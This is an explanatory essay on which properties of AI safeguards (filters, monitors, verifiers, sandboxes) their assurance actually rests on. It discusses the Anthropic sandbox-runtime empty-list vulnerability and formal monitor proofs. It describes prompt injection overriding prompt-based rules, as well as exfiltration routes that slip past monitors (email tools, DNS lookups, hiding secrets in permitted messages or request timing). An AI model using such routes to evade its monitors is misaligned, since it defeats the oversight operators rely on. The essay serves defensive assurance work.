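# Which Properties of an AI Safeguard Its Assurance Rests On

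## What assurance means and which properties are credited with it

Companies that deploy AI systems add safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to prevent or detect harmful behaviour. Vendors and researchers often call a safeguard trustworthy because it is deterministic, formally specified, simple, auditable or independent, or because it runs outside the model. Whoever approves the system needs to know whether the safety claim depends on the property cited.

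The approver is looking for assurance. *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), written from the viewpoint of engineers of critical systems such as flight control, calls a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will show certain harmful behaviours never or very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to work). A usable claim therefore states which harm the safeguard prevents, against whom, in which setting and how reliably.

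Assurance depends on the evidence that a system is safe, so it is distinct from safety itself. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, remarks that only the omniscient know whether safety claims are true, so everyone else has to settle for justified belief. A system can be safe without enough evidence to justify believing so, or unsafe even though the evidence justifies believing it is safe.

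A system may be safe even if nobody has grounds to say so. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, discussed "tiger teams", groups that test a computer system by trying to break into it. Finding a flaw is informative, but Anderson held that if the team finds none, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who was on the team.

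A confident argument may also be wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2013) recounted in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*. The aircraft had a safety case, a document arguing from evidence that it was safe to fly. The official review, as excerpted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that the safety case missed the key dangers. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, see a newer route to the same failure, because AI tools can now produce safety documents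 that look coherent but have no human understanding behind them.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A filter checks text on its way into or out of a model. Llama Guard, for example, is a small language model that sorts inputs and outputs into hazard categories. A list of banned phrases is a cruder filter.

A monitor tracks what an AI agent (a model that calls tools or runs code) does and can stop the run. For example, the monitor might be a second model that reads each command before it executes and halts the agent if the command would wipe a disk.

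A verifier checks work against written requirements. For example, an AI might write a program and a proof that the program never changes files outside one folder. A proof checker then checks each step of the proof before anyone runs the program.

A sandbox limits what running code can reach. The simplest example is a container with no network connection. *AgentTrust* (2026) also lists gVisor and seccomp, two tools that restrict how a program interacts with the operating system.

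These kinds of safeguard overlap in practice. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) describes a simulated airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already flown, because the rule against doing so was only in the agent's prompt. A few lines of code in front of the cancellation tool would prevent this. That code could be called either a filter or a monitor, and it is a good example for explaining the remaining terms.

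The specification states in writing what the safeguard must allow and refuse. In the airline example, it forbids cancellation once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. For the airline, this includes the flight-status database, the code that routes every cancellation through the check, and the underlying operating system. If the database lists a departed flight as pending, the check allows the cancellation even though it follows its specification exactly.

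The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard lets through. If 1,000 forbidden requests arrive and 20 pass, the miss rate is 2 percent. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms, which are harmless cases that the safeguard blocks, because a filter that blocks everything misses nothing. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a trade-off between the two errors is unavoidable when a rule is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right verdict in every case, and the model could produce any string of text. Under these conditions, every guard errs on infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The limit applies to rules about the meaning or effect of a text, but not to a fixed list of banned phrasings. The theorem does not establish how often errors occur in use,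 so a guard with infinitely many wrong verdicts may still have a low miss rate.

### Six properties and the case for each

A deterministic safeguard always gives the same verdict on the same input. Microsoft's *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026), a design decision for a toolkit that governs AI agents, argues that decisions to allow or deny an action "cannot depend on model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". Fixed rules make the outcomes reproducible and explainable, which supports reliable tests and audit trails, and they need little enough computation to run before every action. Microsoft also acknowledges that any nuanced reading of open text then has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the rules.

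The argument for deterministic safeguards is mostly about evidence. A test that passes today is some evidence of how the safeguard will behave tomorrow, which is a real but modest advantage. Ewing (2026) goes much further in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, arguing that true safety requires a deterministic layer that enforces rigid rules. But a deterministic rule that is wrong about a case is wrong about it every time. Toback points out in *Deterministic AI Guardrails* that the idea is also not new, since most serious deployments already surround the model with fixed checks.

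A rule has formal semantics when it is written in a language where every expression has one exact meaning, so that people can prove things about the rule. Hong and colleagues give the best reason for wanting this. They argue that where a single incident can do severe damage, the operator wants to rule out certain actions, even under attack, and knowing how an agent usually behaves is not enough. In their tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52 to 20 percent on one benchmark, a large improvement but not a guarantee. They judged that symbolic checks, meaning explicit rules in code, could enforce 74 percent of the requirements in three benchmarks, and that 95 percent of those needed only simple, lightweight checks.

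The three benchmarks were favourable cases, though, because each covers an agent with a narrow job and clear rules. Of the 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85 percent stated no verifiable requirements. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) finds that no formal, decidable policy language exists yet for rules about natural language. A formal guarantee also covers only what its terms specify. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) states that its own "certified" safety holds relative to fixed predicates or stated statistical assumptions.

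An external safeguard runs outside the model, where the model's output cannot rewrite it. It is usually contrasted with instructions in a prompt, which may guide a model but do not guarantee its behavior. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement.

Simplicity means little code and few parts. Bloomfield and Rushby favor it in critical components because complexity causes faults and makes existing faults harder to find.

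An auditable safeguard leaves records that let people reconstruct what it did and why. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging can itself be a critical function, because investigators need the logs after a failure. They cite the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose failures were very hard to prove.

Independence from the model means that the safeguard shares no weights, training or control with the model it guards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined reduce risk by adjusting the AI model itself, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Independence is easy to confuse with externality. A monitor built from a second copy of the same model is external because it runs outside the first copy, but it is not independent, since it has the same weights and training.

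### Anderson's reference monitor

Long before AI agents, Anderson's report set out what a safeguard needs if people are to rely on it against an adversary. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. The safeguard had to hold against a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor had to meet three conditions.

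- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The first condition is necessary because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The second, which security engineers now call "complete mediation", means that any program that runs with the checking suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, or trusted base, and must meet the other conditions too. Anderson also listed requirements that the three conditions leave out, among them reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

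The third condition is that somebody must be able to establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, because otherwise there is no basis for certifying it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates being small enough with being capable of a proof of correctness. Smallness matters because it makes the analysis possible, so it adds nothing if nobody does the analysis, and a complete proof of a large mechanism would serve the same purpose.

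Anderson applied the conditions to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is treated as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had already broken in, which showed that it could be tampered with.

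Anderson's three conditions do not include determinism. Perhaps Anderson took it for granted, since every candidate in 1972 was conventional software. But GCOS III was also conventional software and failed all three conditions, so determinism was not sufficient. An assessor can test whether a given claim needs determinism by removing it from the argument and checking whether the claim still follows.

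### Two meanings of "independent"

When Hong and colleagues describe judge models as "independent of the agent", they mean that the judge is a separate model. People who stack safeguards usually need the stronger property of failure independence, which means that the rate at which two safeguards miss the same case is no higher than the product of their miss rates. If each misses 1 in 100 harmful cases and their failures are independent, both miss the same case in 1 in 10,000 harmful cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second safeguard catches nothing that the first missed, and the joint miss rate stays at 1 in 100.

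Separate systems do not necessarily fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply their failure probabilities, because some situations are hard for every system. In their example from San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. A test set is unlikely to have included this situation, so two perception systems with different designs and training data could both have failed. The problem persists as engineers work through the difficult cases, because rare and strange situations keep arising.

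They accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, and that modest confidence in independence is attainable. They object to claiming the full product of the components' failure rates, because validating it would take about as much testing as validating an extremely low failure rate directly. The sensible course for AI monitors is to measure how often they fail together.

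### What classical assurance requires

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, classical assurance begins with hazards, which are circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers identify them, change the design to remove or reduce them, and write requirements for what the system must do in its environment. Someone must then validate the requirements by showing that a system meeting them would be safe. The next three checks are that the specification satisfies the requirements (intent), that the implementation satisfies the specification (correctness), and that any part of the implementation not traceable to a requirement does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). An assurance case combines the results in a structured argument from evidence to claim.

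Testing alone is impractical when failures must be extremely rare. A catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about one half. One way to derive this figure is to treat all failure rates as equally likely before testing. After *n* hours without failure, the probability of surviving *t* more is then *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *n*. Establishing even a one-half chance of running a billion hours without failure therefore takes about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

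Analysis of the design is what makes the sum manageable. Rushby's formula for the probability of failure on a demand is

P(failure) = P(failure, if the system is faulty) × (1 − P(the system has no faults)).

Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 demands. A regulator who assumes that the system is faulty must show by testing alone that it meets this target. If examining the design justifies 90 percent confidence that the system has no faults, testing only has to show that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 demands, which takes far fewer tests.

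The case against testing alone depends on how demanding the claim is. For a target of one in 1,000, Bloomfield and Rushby grant that direct testing might be feasible if the tests are a random sample of real use, each result is judged correctly, and the future resembles the past. An attacker undermines the first and third conditions by choosing inputs to get past the safeguard. A good score on a fixed test set is therefore weaker support for a filter that faces attackers than for one that only has to catch honest mistakes.

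Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers cannot at present understand the design of an AI model well enough to assure it. They prefer to place little trust in the model and guard it with simpler components that engineers can analyse, such as a conventional navigation system that overrides an AI pilot when the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace. The guard still needs the right requirements, and aviation suggests that these are harder to get right than the implementation is to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify the implementation. The failures came from the requirements, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

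## How to state a safeguard's claim and test which properties it needs

Nobody can test the claim "our sandbox is secure", because it leaves open what would count as a failure. The assessor's first job is to get the claim into a form that could turn out to be false. Besides the harm, the adversary, the setting and the rate, the claim should state the period it covers. For a sandbox on a company's build servers, the result might be:

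> With network access set to "none", code that the coding agent runs in this version of the sandbox never sends data to an outside machine, even if the code comes from an attacker, provided the attacker cannot change the server's settings.

The allowed failure rate here is zero, so one connection refutes the claim. The period ends when the company installs a new version. A filter's claim would usually allow some failures, such as up to 2 misses per 100 harmful requests from ordinary users over a year.

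Whether a claim can be proved often depends on the setting it covers. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss automatic emergency braking, which relies on a simple sensor such as radar and on well-understood vehicle dynamics. They think engineers can give strong assurance for it within a narrow setting, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". The brake does nothing about other hazards, and it can cause a rear-end collision by stopping the car unnecessarily. A claim that the car avoids collisions would therefore be false even when the brake worked as designed.

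### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case connects a claim to its evidence through an argument. Suppose the claim is that code in a sandbox cannot reach the internet, and the evidence is a log of 500 test runs in which hostile code tried and failed. The argument has to justify extending that result to every other run, including runs of code that no tester thought of. It could be that the operating system gives the sandbox no network connection, so the code cannot reach the internet whatever it tries.

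The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator sets goals, and the company has to show how it meets them. The paper also reports the criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate. Industries adopted them because they looked sensible. An approver should therefore not treat a well-organised case as a reason to trust the system. Writing a case is useful because it sets out each step of the reasoning so that others can challenge it.

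Engineers call such an attack a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt some part of the case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone that "can safely fly in current wind conditions", unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which are easy to illustrate with the 500 test runs:

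- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, such as a run in which data got out.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the test machine had no network cable, so every attempt would have failed anyway.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Perhaps the testers tried only web requests, and code can also smuggle data out in the lookups that turn website names into addresses.

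In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building these cases, an open defeater leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it unsupported until the team refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025). This rule is strict, but it stops a team from making up for a gap in the argument with a large amount of evidence about something else. The aim, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), is "indefeasible confidence", which means that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

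Gohar and colleagues want each challenge to an assurance case to come with a rationale and a scope, because no case would ever be finished if every vague worry counted. They cite Rushby's view that nobody can falsify a challenge that lacks a defined scope. For example, "The sandbox might leak" is too vague to investigate, but a tester can check in a minute whether the sandbox leaks when the list of permitted websites is empty.

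The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may not look hard for problems. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice and proposes a process in which the writers search for ways the system may be unsafe.

### Separating safety from confidence

A safety case can also fail by including too much. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) complain that engineers include anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system". The argument then becomes unfocused, and nobody notices that necessary steps are missing. They propose splitting it into a safety argument, which contains only what has a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why anyone should believe the safety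 argument.

Their example is an insulin pump. The safety argument covers how the pump prevents one hazard, an overdose, in each of the ways it delivers insulin. The confidence argument covers whether the list of delivery methods is complete and whether the design document describes the real pump. They also ask whether the word processor could have corrupted the document, but they accept that risk because nobody has reported such faults and tests on the pump itself would expose a mismatch.

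Hawkins and colleagues call this kind of gap in knowledge an assurance deficit. To decide whether one is tolerable, they ask how likely the missing evidence is to be unfavorable, and how much of the safety argument would fail if it were. For instance, if nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, the first question is how likely a check is to find one.

Praise for AI safeguards usually mixes the two arguments. The fact that a sandbox has no network connection belongs in the safety argument, because the missing connection keeps the data in. The fact that its code is short belongs in the confidence argument, because short code doesn't stop data from leaving but does make it easier to check that the connection is missing. Carrying properties therefore mostly belong in the safety argument and supporting properties in the confidence argument. Supporting properties still matter a great deal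 in practice, because an approver who has no way to establish a carrying property can only assume it holds.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have left out much of the method.

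They criticize a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The template puts evidence directly under the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. I think the missing argument matters because test results show only that a model failed particular tasks with particular tools.

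Concluding "no risk" from the test results requires arguing that the tasks cover the dangerous attacks and that the testers got the model's best performance. If that argument isn't written down, a reviewer has no inference to challenge. The claim also doesn't specify a rate or an adversary, and no finite set of tests could establish that a risk is zero.

Feakins and colleagues also object that much of the AI work starts too late, with a finished model that is judged safe to deploy because testers found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes do not crash. They want a safety case to start with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired.

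For a safeguard, this objection applies most clearly after deployment, since a new release can break what the old one did correctly. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* suggests handling this with a separate argument about the system in operation, connected to the design argument at marked points. Some development history can also belong in the safety argument, such as leaving weapons data out of a model's training, because that may directly reduce the harm, while a record of careful design meetings only adds confidence.

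An assessor should also state in the claim how much damage counts as harm, because the same fault may refute a claim that the safeguard prevents all data loss without refuting a claim that it prevents catastrophes. Some of this literature counts only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level.

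### The removal test and the contrast test

Once the claim is fixed, the assessor lists the premises meant to establish it. In the airline example, the claim is that the agent never cancels a trip that the passenger has begun. The premises might be that every cancellation goes through the check, that the agent cannot alter the check, that the flight database is accurate, and that the check refuses whenever the database shows a flown segment. If the claim does not follow from all the premises together, the argument needs repair before the assessor can learn much from testing its properties.

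In the removal test, we drop one property, hold the rest fixed and see whether the claim still follows. If the agent could alter the check, it could delete the refusal and the claim would no longer follow, so tamper resistance is a carrying property. Suppose instead that the check is not deterministic, and that it refuses every forbidden cancellation but also some permitted ones at random. The claim would still follow, so determinism is not a carrying property.

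If the claim still holds without the property, the assessor asks whether losing the property would make any carrying property harder to establish. Determinism is a supporting property because, without it, test results would be a weaker guide to later behaviour. A property is idle if removing it has neither effect. The brand of server that runs the airline's check is probably idle.

The contrast test is to find a case where the property holds but the claim fails. For example, a wrong entry in the airline's flight database can let a forbidden cancellation through even though the check is deterministic. Such a case does not prove that the property is unnecessary. The same database error defeats the claim even when the agent cannot alter the check, yet the claim still depends on tamper resistance.

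A contrast case is most useful next to a similar case in which the claim held. Any difference between the two may be the property that matters. The assessor should also look for a case in which all the listed premises hold but the claim still fails, which would mean the list is incomplete.

### What the tests can miss

Removing properties one at a time gives misleading results when two of them do the same job. For example, if a sandbox and a separate firewall both block the network, removing either block still leaves the data contained, so the claim appears to need neither. Removing both lets the data out. The remedy is to also test removing such properties together, and to record that the claim needs at least one of them. Testing every combination of six properties would mean 64 cases, but most can be skipped because few consist of properties that do the same job.

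The contrast test has the opposite weakness with properties that work only in combination. A claim about catching misconduct may need both a log and someone to read it, but each looks useless on its own.

Holding the other properties fixed can also require imagining a hypothetical safeguard. Moving a real safeguard inside the model's own process often makes it easy to tamper with. To test externality alone, the assessor has to imagine one that runs in the model's process but in memory that the agent's code cannot change. If the claim still follows, the claim depends on tamper resistance, and running outside the model is one way to get that resistance.

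The results of both tests depend on what the assessor supplies. Removal tests only one argument, and a different argument might establish the same claim without the property. It also gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much less probable the claim becomes when a premise weakens. When a search for contrast cases finds none, that result depends on who was looking, as it does with Anderson's tiger teams.

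A change of adversary can change the verdict on a property. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, at random and independently each time. A claim about honest users who ask once can tolerate the randomness. But if an attacker sends the same request 100 times, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

A deterministic filter that blocks a request once will block it every time. So a claim that repeating a request never helps an attacker requires either a deterministic filter or a limit on repeated attempts. Rewording the request is a separate problem, because any wording that gets past a deterministic filter once will keep getting past it.

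The insulin pump's safety argument has a similar difficulty. It separates doses the patient commands from doses the patient does not. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and that the definition may not settle which group a dose commanded by an attacker belongs to. The argument could therefore be sound when the patient is careless but still have a gap when a stranger attacks the pump.

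### An empty list in Anthropic's sandbox

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes Anthropic's sandbox-runtime as a tool that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, enforcing these limits at the level of the operating system. Operators use the `allowedDomains` setting to list the websites a program may contact. According to the documentation, an empty list blocked all network access, but in versions before 0.0.16 it blocked nothing.

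The official advisory, GitHub's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), confirms that sandboxed code could make outside network requests if the policy listed no allowed domains. Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479*, from a security company's vulnerability database, traces the fault to one line:

`const needsNetworkProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0`

The line was meant to check whether the sandbox needed a proxy, which lets traffic through only to permitted sites. With one site on the list, the length was 1, so the check returned true and the proxy ran. With an empty list, it returned false, which was reasonable because there was no permitted traffic to pass on. But the program used the same result to decide whether to restrict the network at all, so an empty list left the network unrestricted.

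The fault was easy to miss in testing because the sandbox left the network open only when the operator's list was as strict as possible, permitting no sites at all. A tester who permitted one site and then tried to reach another would have found the sandbox working.

Version 0.0.16 separates the two decisions. According to Miggo, the sandbox now restricts the network whenever the operator supplies any network configuration, even an empty list. On Linux, it gives the program a new, empty network environment with no outside connection unless the sandbox supplies one to the proxy.

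The two tests give the following results for the claim that code in the sandbox cannot reach an outside machine when the operator sets an empty list.

| Property | Does the claim follow without it? | Did it hold before 0.0.16? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Yes, if every launch still blocks the network | Yes | Supporting |
| External to the model | Yes, if the code still cannot alter the sandbox | Yes | Supporting |
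| Simple | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
| Open to inspection | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
| Shares no weights or training with the model | Yes | Yes | Idle |
| The code cannot alter the sandbox | No | Not at issue | Carrying |
| Every route to the network is covered | No | Not at issue | Carrying |
| An empty list leads to a full block | No | No | Carrying |

The first five properties held both before and after the patch, so they cannot explain why the claim failed in only one version. The versions differed in whether the program behaved as documented. Simplicity does not explain the failure either, since the correct version has one more variable than the faulty one.

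The supporting properties could have helped somebody find the fault, but only if they read the faulty line or tested the sandbox with an empty list. The code was public and the line was short. Because the sandbox was deterministic, a single attempt to connect in that test would have exposed the problem. Determinism also meant that every launch with an empty list left the network open.

Separation from the model's weights is idle here because the operating system blocks a connection without using any model. The same separation could matter a lot for a monitor that is itself a language model. These labels describe a property's role in one claim, so an assessor has to work them out again for each new claim.

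GitHub rated the vulnerability as low severity, and INCIBE gives the score as 1.8 out of 10. The score is lower because an attack requires particular conditions. For an operator who relied on the empty list, those conditions were always met, and the claim was false. Severity scores are meant to help people decide what to patch first, and they are a poor guide to whether a specific claim holds.

The right behaviour for an empty list is also a matter of convention. Blaxel, another sandbox provider, has a setting with the same name but documents the opposite rule, under which an empty list allows everything the operator has not expressly forbidden, so code that opens the network in response to an empty list is correct there. An operator who copied a configuration from Anthropic's tool to Blaxel's could lose the protection even if neither tool had a bug. The assurance therefore rests on the program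 doing what the operator relies on it to do.

### What a guard can observe

A guard with a correct rule can still act only on the information that reaches it. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, give a mathematical account of when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. In their example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft application and records a message that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the edited one.

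They call reliance justified when the claim is reliable, the evidence is current, the agent has the authority to act and the proposed change is acceptable. A guard has to judge this from what it observes. Let *W* be the set of situations that might be real, and let obs(*w*) be what the guard sees in situation *w*. The guard is sound if

it accepts an observation *o* only when every *w* in *W* with obs(*w*) = *o* is acceptable.

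If the guard receives only the message "ready", the draft may or may not have changed since the check. A changed draft is unacceptable, so a sound guard must refuse, which causes false alarms when the draft is unchanged. If the guard also receives the time of the last edit, it can accept unchanged drafts and refuse changed ones.

Alglave and Cousot prove in general that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases if and only if no two situations that give it the same information require opposite decisions. The guard must treat such a pair alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Another source of information can fix this, but a better rule cannot. Deciding whether some set of at most *k* sources is enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

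In Alglave and Cousot's account, a guard can be sound without being deterministic. A guard that sometimes refused an acceptable request at random would still be sound, because soundness restricts only what the guard accepts. The components around the guard may also give different answers when called twice. Their argument that a guarded system obeys its policy requires that every accepted action passes the checks, that passing the checks implies permission under the policy, and that the records match what the components returned. Dropping any of these conditions breaks the argument, so the assurance rests on all three.

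The same reasoning explains the fault in sandbox-runtime. An operator who wanted no network sandbox and an operator who wanted every connection blocked both produced a list of length zero. They needed opposite decisions, so no rule based only on the list's length could have worked for both. The patch works because the program now also checks whether the operator supplied a network configuration.

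The guarantee is relative to *W*, which someone has to supply. Alglave and Cousot state that their framework does not construct or verify its inputs, including the policy and domain knowledge. If *W* omits a route to the network, such as the misconfigured connections behind several incidents during AI evaluations in 2026, data can still get out even if the guard meets the definition of soundness.

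## Sandboxes: checking that every path is covered

People often trust a sandbox because it runs outside the model. The usual alternative is a rule in the prompt, such as "stay in this folder". The model receives that rule as text, mixed with the user's request, web pages and file contents. An attacker who controls one of those pages can add text telling the model to ignore the rule, and the model cannot reliably tell the operator's instructions from the attacker's.

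*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor and finds that they fail all three. The model might not follow the rule, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify it because its effect depends on a neural network. Some developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above other text. Li and colleagues judge that this training partly meets the first condition but neither of the other two.

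Moving the rule into ordinary code outside the model prevents the attacker's text from overriding it, because the text cannot rewrite the code. But some actions may never reach that code, so Li and colleagues call outside placement "necessary but not sufficient". By the removal test, "necessary" is slightly too strong, because outside placement matters only as a way to make the check tamper-resistant. In practice, developers put the check outside because prompts and training have not provided that resistance.

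Suppose a company claims that its customer-service agent never sends customer data outside the company. The sandbox blocks network connections from any code the agent runs. But the agent also has an email tool, which runs on another server, so the sandbox can't stop an email with the data attached. The sandbox is external and works as designed, but the claim is false because it doesn't cover the email tool.

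### A proof that assumes nothing about the model

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds for any model, including a hostile one. In the paper's example, a security firm uses an agent to test a client's websites. The agent may contact only subdomains of example.com and may make at most 10,000 requests, all of them read-only. It may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

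A monitor receives each action *e* that the agent proposes, along with the history *τ* of actions it has already let through. It allows *e* only if all of these conditions hold:

- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this type of action.
- The contract does not expressly forbid it.
- The cost of *e* plus the total cost of the actions in *τ* is within the budget.
- Any disclosure that *e* declares goes to an authorised recipient.

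If a page redirects the agent to example-corp.com, the monitor refuses the next request because the address is out of scope. It does this regardless of the agent's reasons, so it also refuses if hidden text on a page has persuaded the agent to send its findings to a stranger.

The theorem states that, for every finite sequence of proposed actions, the sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract. The proof is a short induction. An empty history satisfies the contract. Refusing an action leaves the history unchanged. The monitor allows an action only if it meets every condition given the history so far, so the longer history still satisfies the contract. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

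The proof doesn't assume that the model behaves well. As with Alglave and Cousot's guard, it doesn't require determinism either, because the induction uses only the fact that every allowed action meets the conditions.

The proof depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Every relevant effect must appear to the monitor as a correctly described event, and the monitor must check that event before the effect happens. A refused action must not be able to go ahead. Lean does not check whether a real system meets these conditions. If the agent gets a tool that bypasses the monitor, the theorem no longer applies.

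A monitor's position also affects which rules it can enforce. A monitor in the operating system can detect which address an encrypted web request is going to, but not whether the request reads a page or submits a form, so it cannot enforce the "reading only" rule. A monitor placed before the encryption is also external to the model, but it can distinguish the two kinds of request and so enforce the rule.

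The guarantee also doesn't cover the contents of an allowed request. An agent could hide a secret in a permitted message or signal it through the timing of its requests. So the theorem supports the claim that the agent stays within the contract, but not the stronger claim that no data leaks.

Vetting each tool in advance is an imperfect substitute for the monitor. David and colleagues show that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. A cautious analysis can still reject every dangerous tool, but it will also reject some harmless ones. They recommend confining new tools in a sandbox that sends all their effects through the monitor.

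### What a protocol leaves to the deployment

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a protocol for approving high-risk actions by AI agents, such as payments. A checker compares one fully specified action with the policies and the required evidence. If the action passes, the system issues a grant that permits it once. The component that makes the payment rechecks the grant immediately before using it.

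In their example, the grant covers a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency, to Alice. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the grant is no longer valid. The grant also cannot pay Alice twice. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded.

All this is useless if the agent also has the password to the account and can pay Bob directly. Wu and colleagues' argument that every protected payment has a valid approval depends on their stated assumptions that the deployment has complete mediation, exclusive control of the necessary credentials, and faithful execution of the approved action. Without complete mediation, a payment can take another route, and without faithful execution, the paying component can make a different payment from the approved one.

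The protocol has four levels of conformance. Even the highest, which requires an independently specified verifier and published tests, does not establish that every payment must go through the approval step. A vendor's certificate of conformance is therefore evidence about how the approval works, and the approver still needs evidence from the installation itself that nobody can pay without approval.

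### Four steps for checking coverage

To get that evidence, the assessor has to work on the installed system. The steps below use the customer-service agent as the example.

1. List every component that can produce the harmful effect. It is best to start from the effect, because a diagram of the sandbox will show only what its designers thought of. Customer data could leave through the agent's code, the email tool, a browser, a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts) or an error-reporting service.
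2. Trace each component's credentials and network routes. A component that holds a password can use it wherever the password works. A component with no outside connection may still be able to ask another component to send something.
3. Try each route from inside, using the exact configuration that will run. Sandbox-runtime, which opened the network when its list of sites was empty, would have passed a test with one site on the list. The tester should also try to change the check itself, for instance by editing its settings.
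4. Break the safeguard and confirm that the route closes. The tester might stop the proxy, cut the monitor's connection or damage its settings file. If data can still get out afterwards, the claim holds only while the safeguard is running properly.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody will test a component that is missing from the list. Blocking all traffic by default helps a great deal, because the assessor then needs to list only the permitted exceptions on that network and any components outside it. This works only if the blocking software has no flaw that the agent can exploit.

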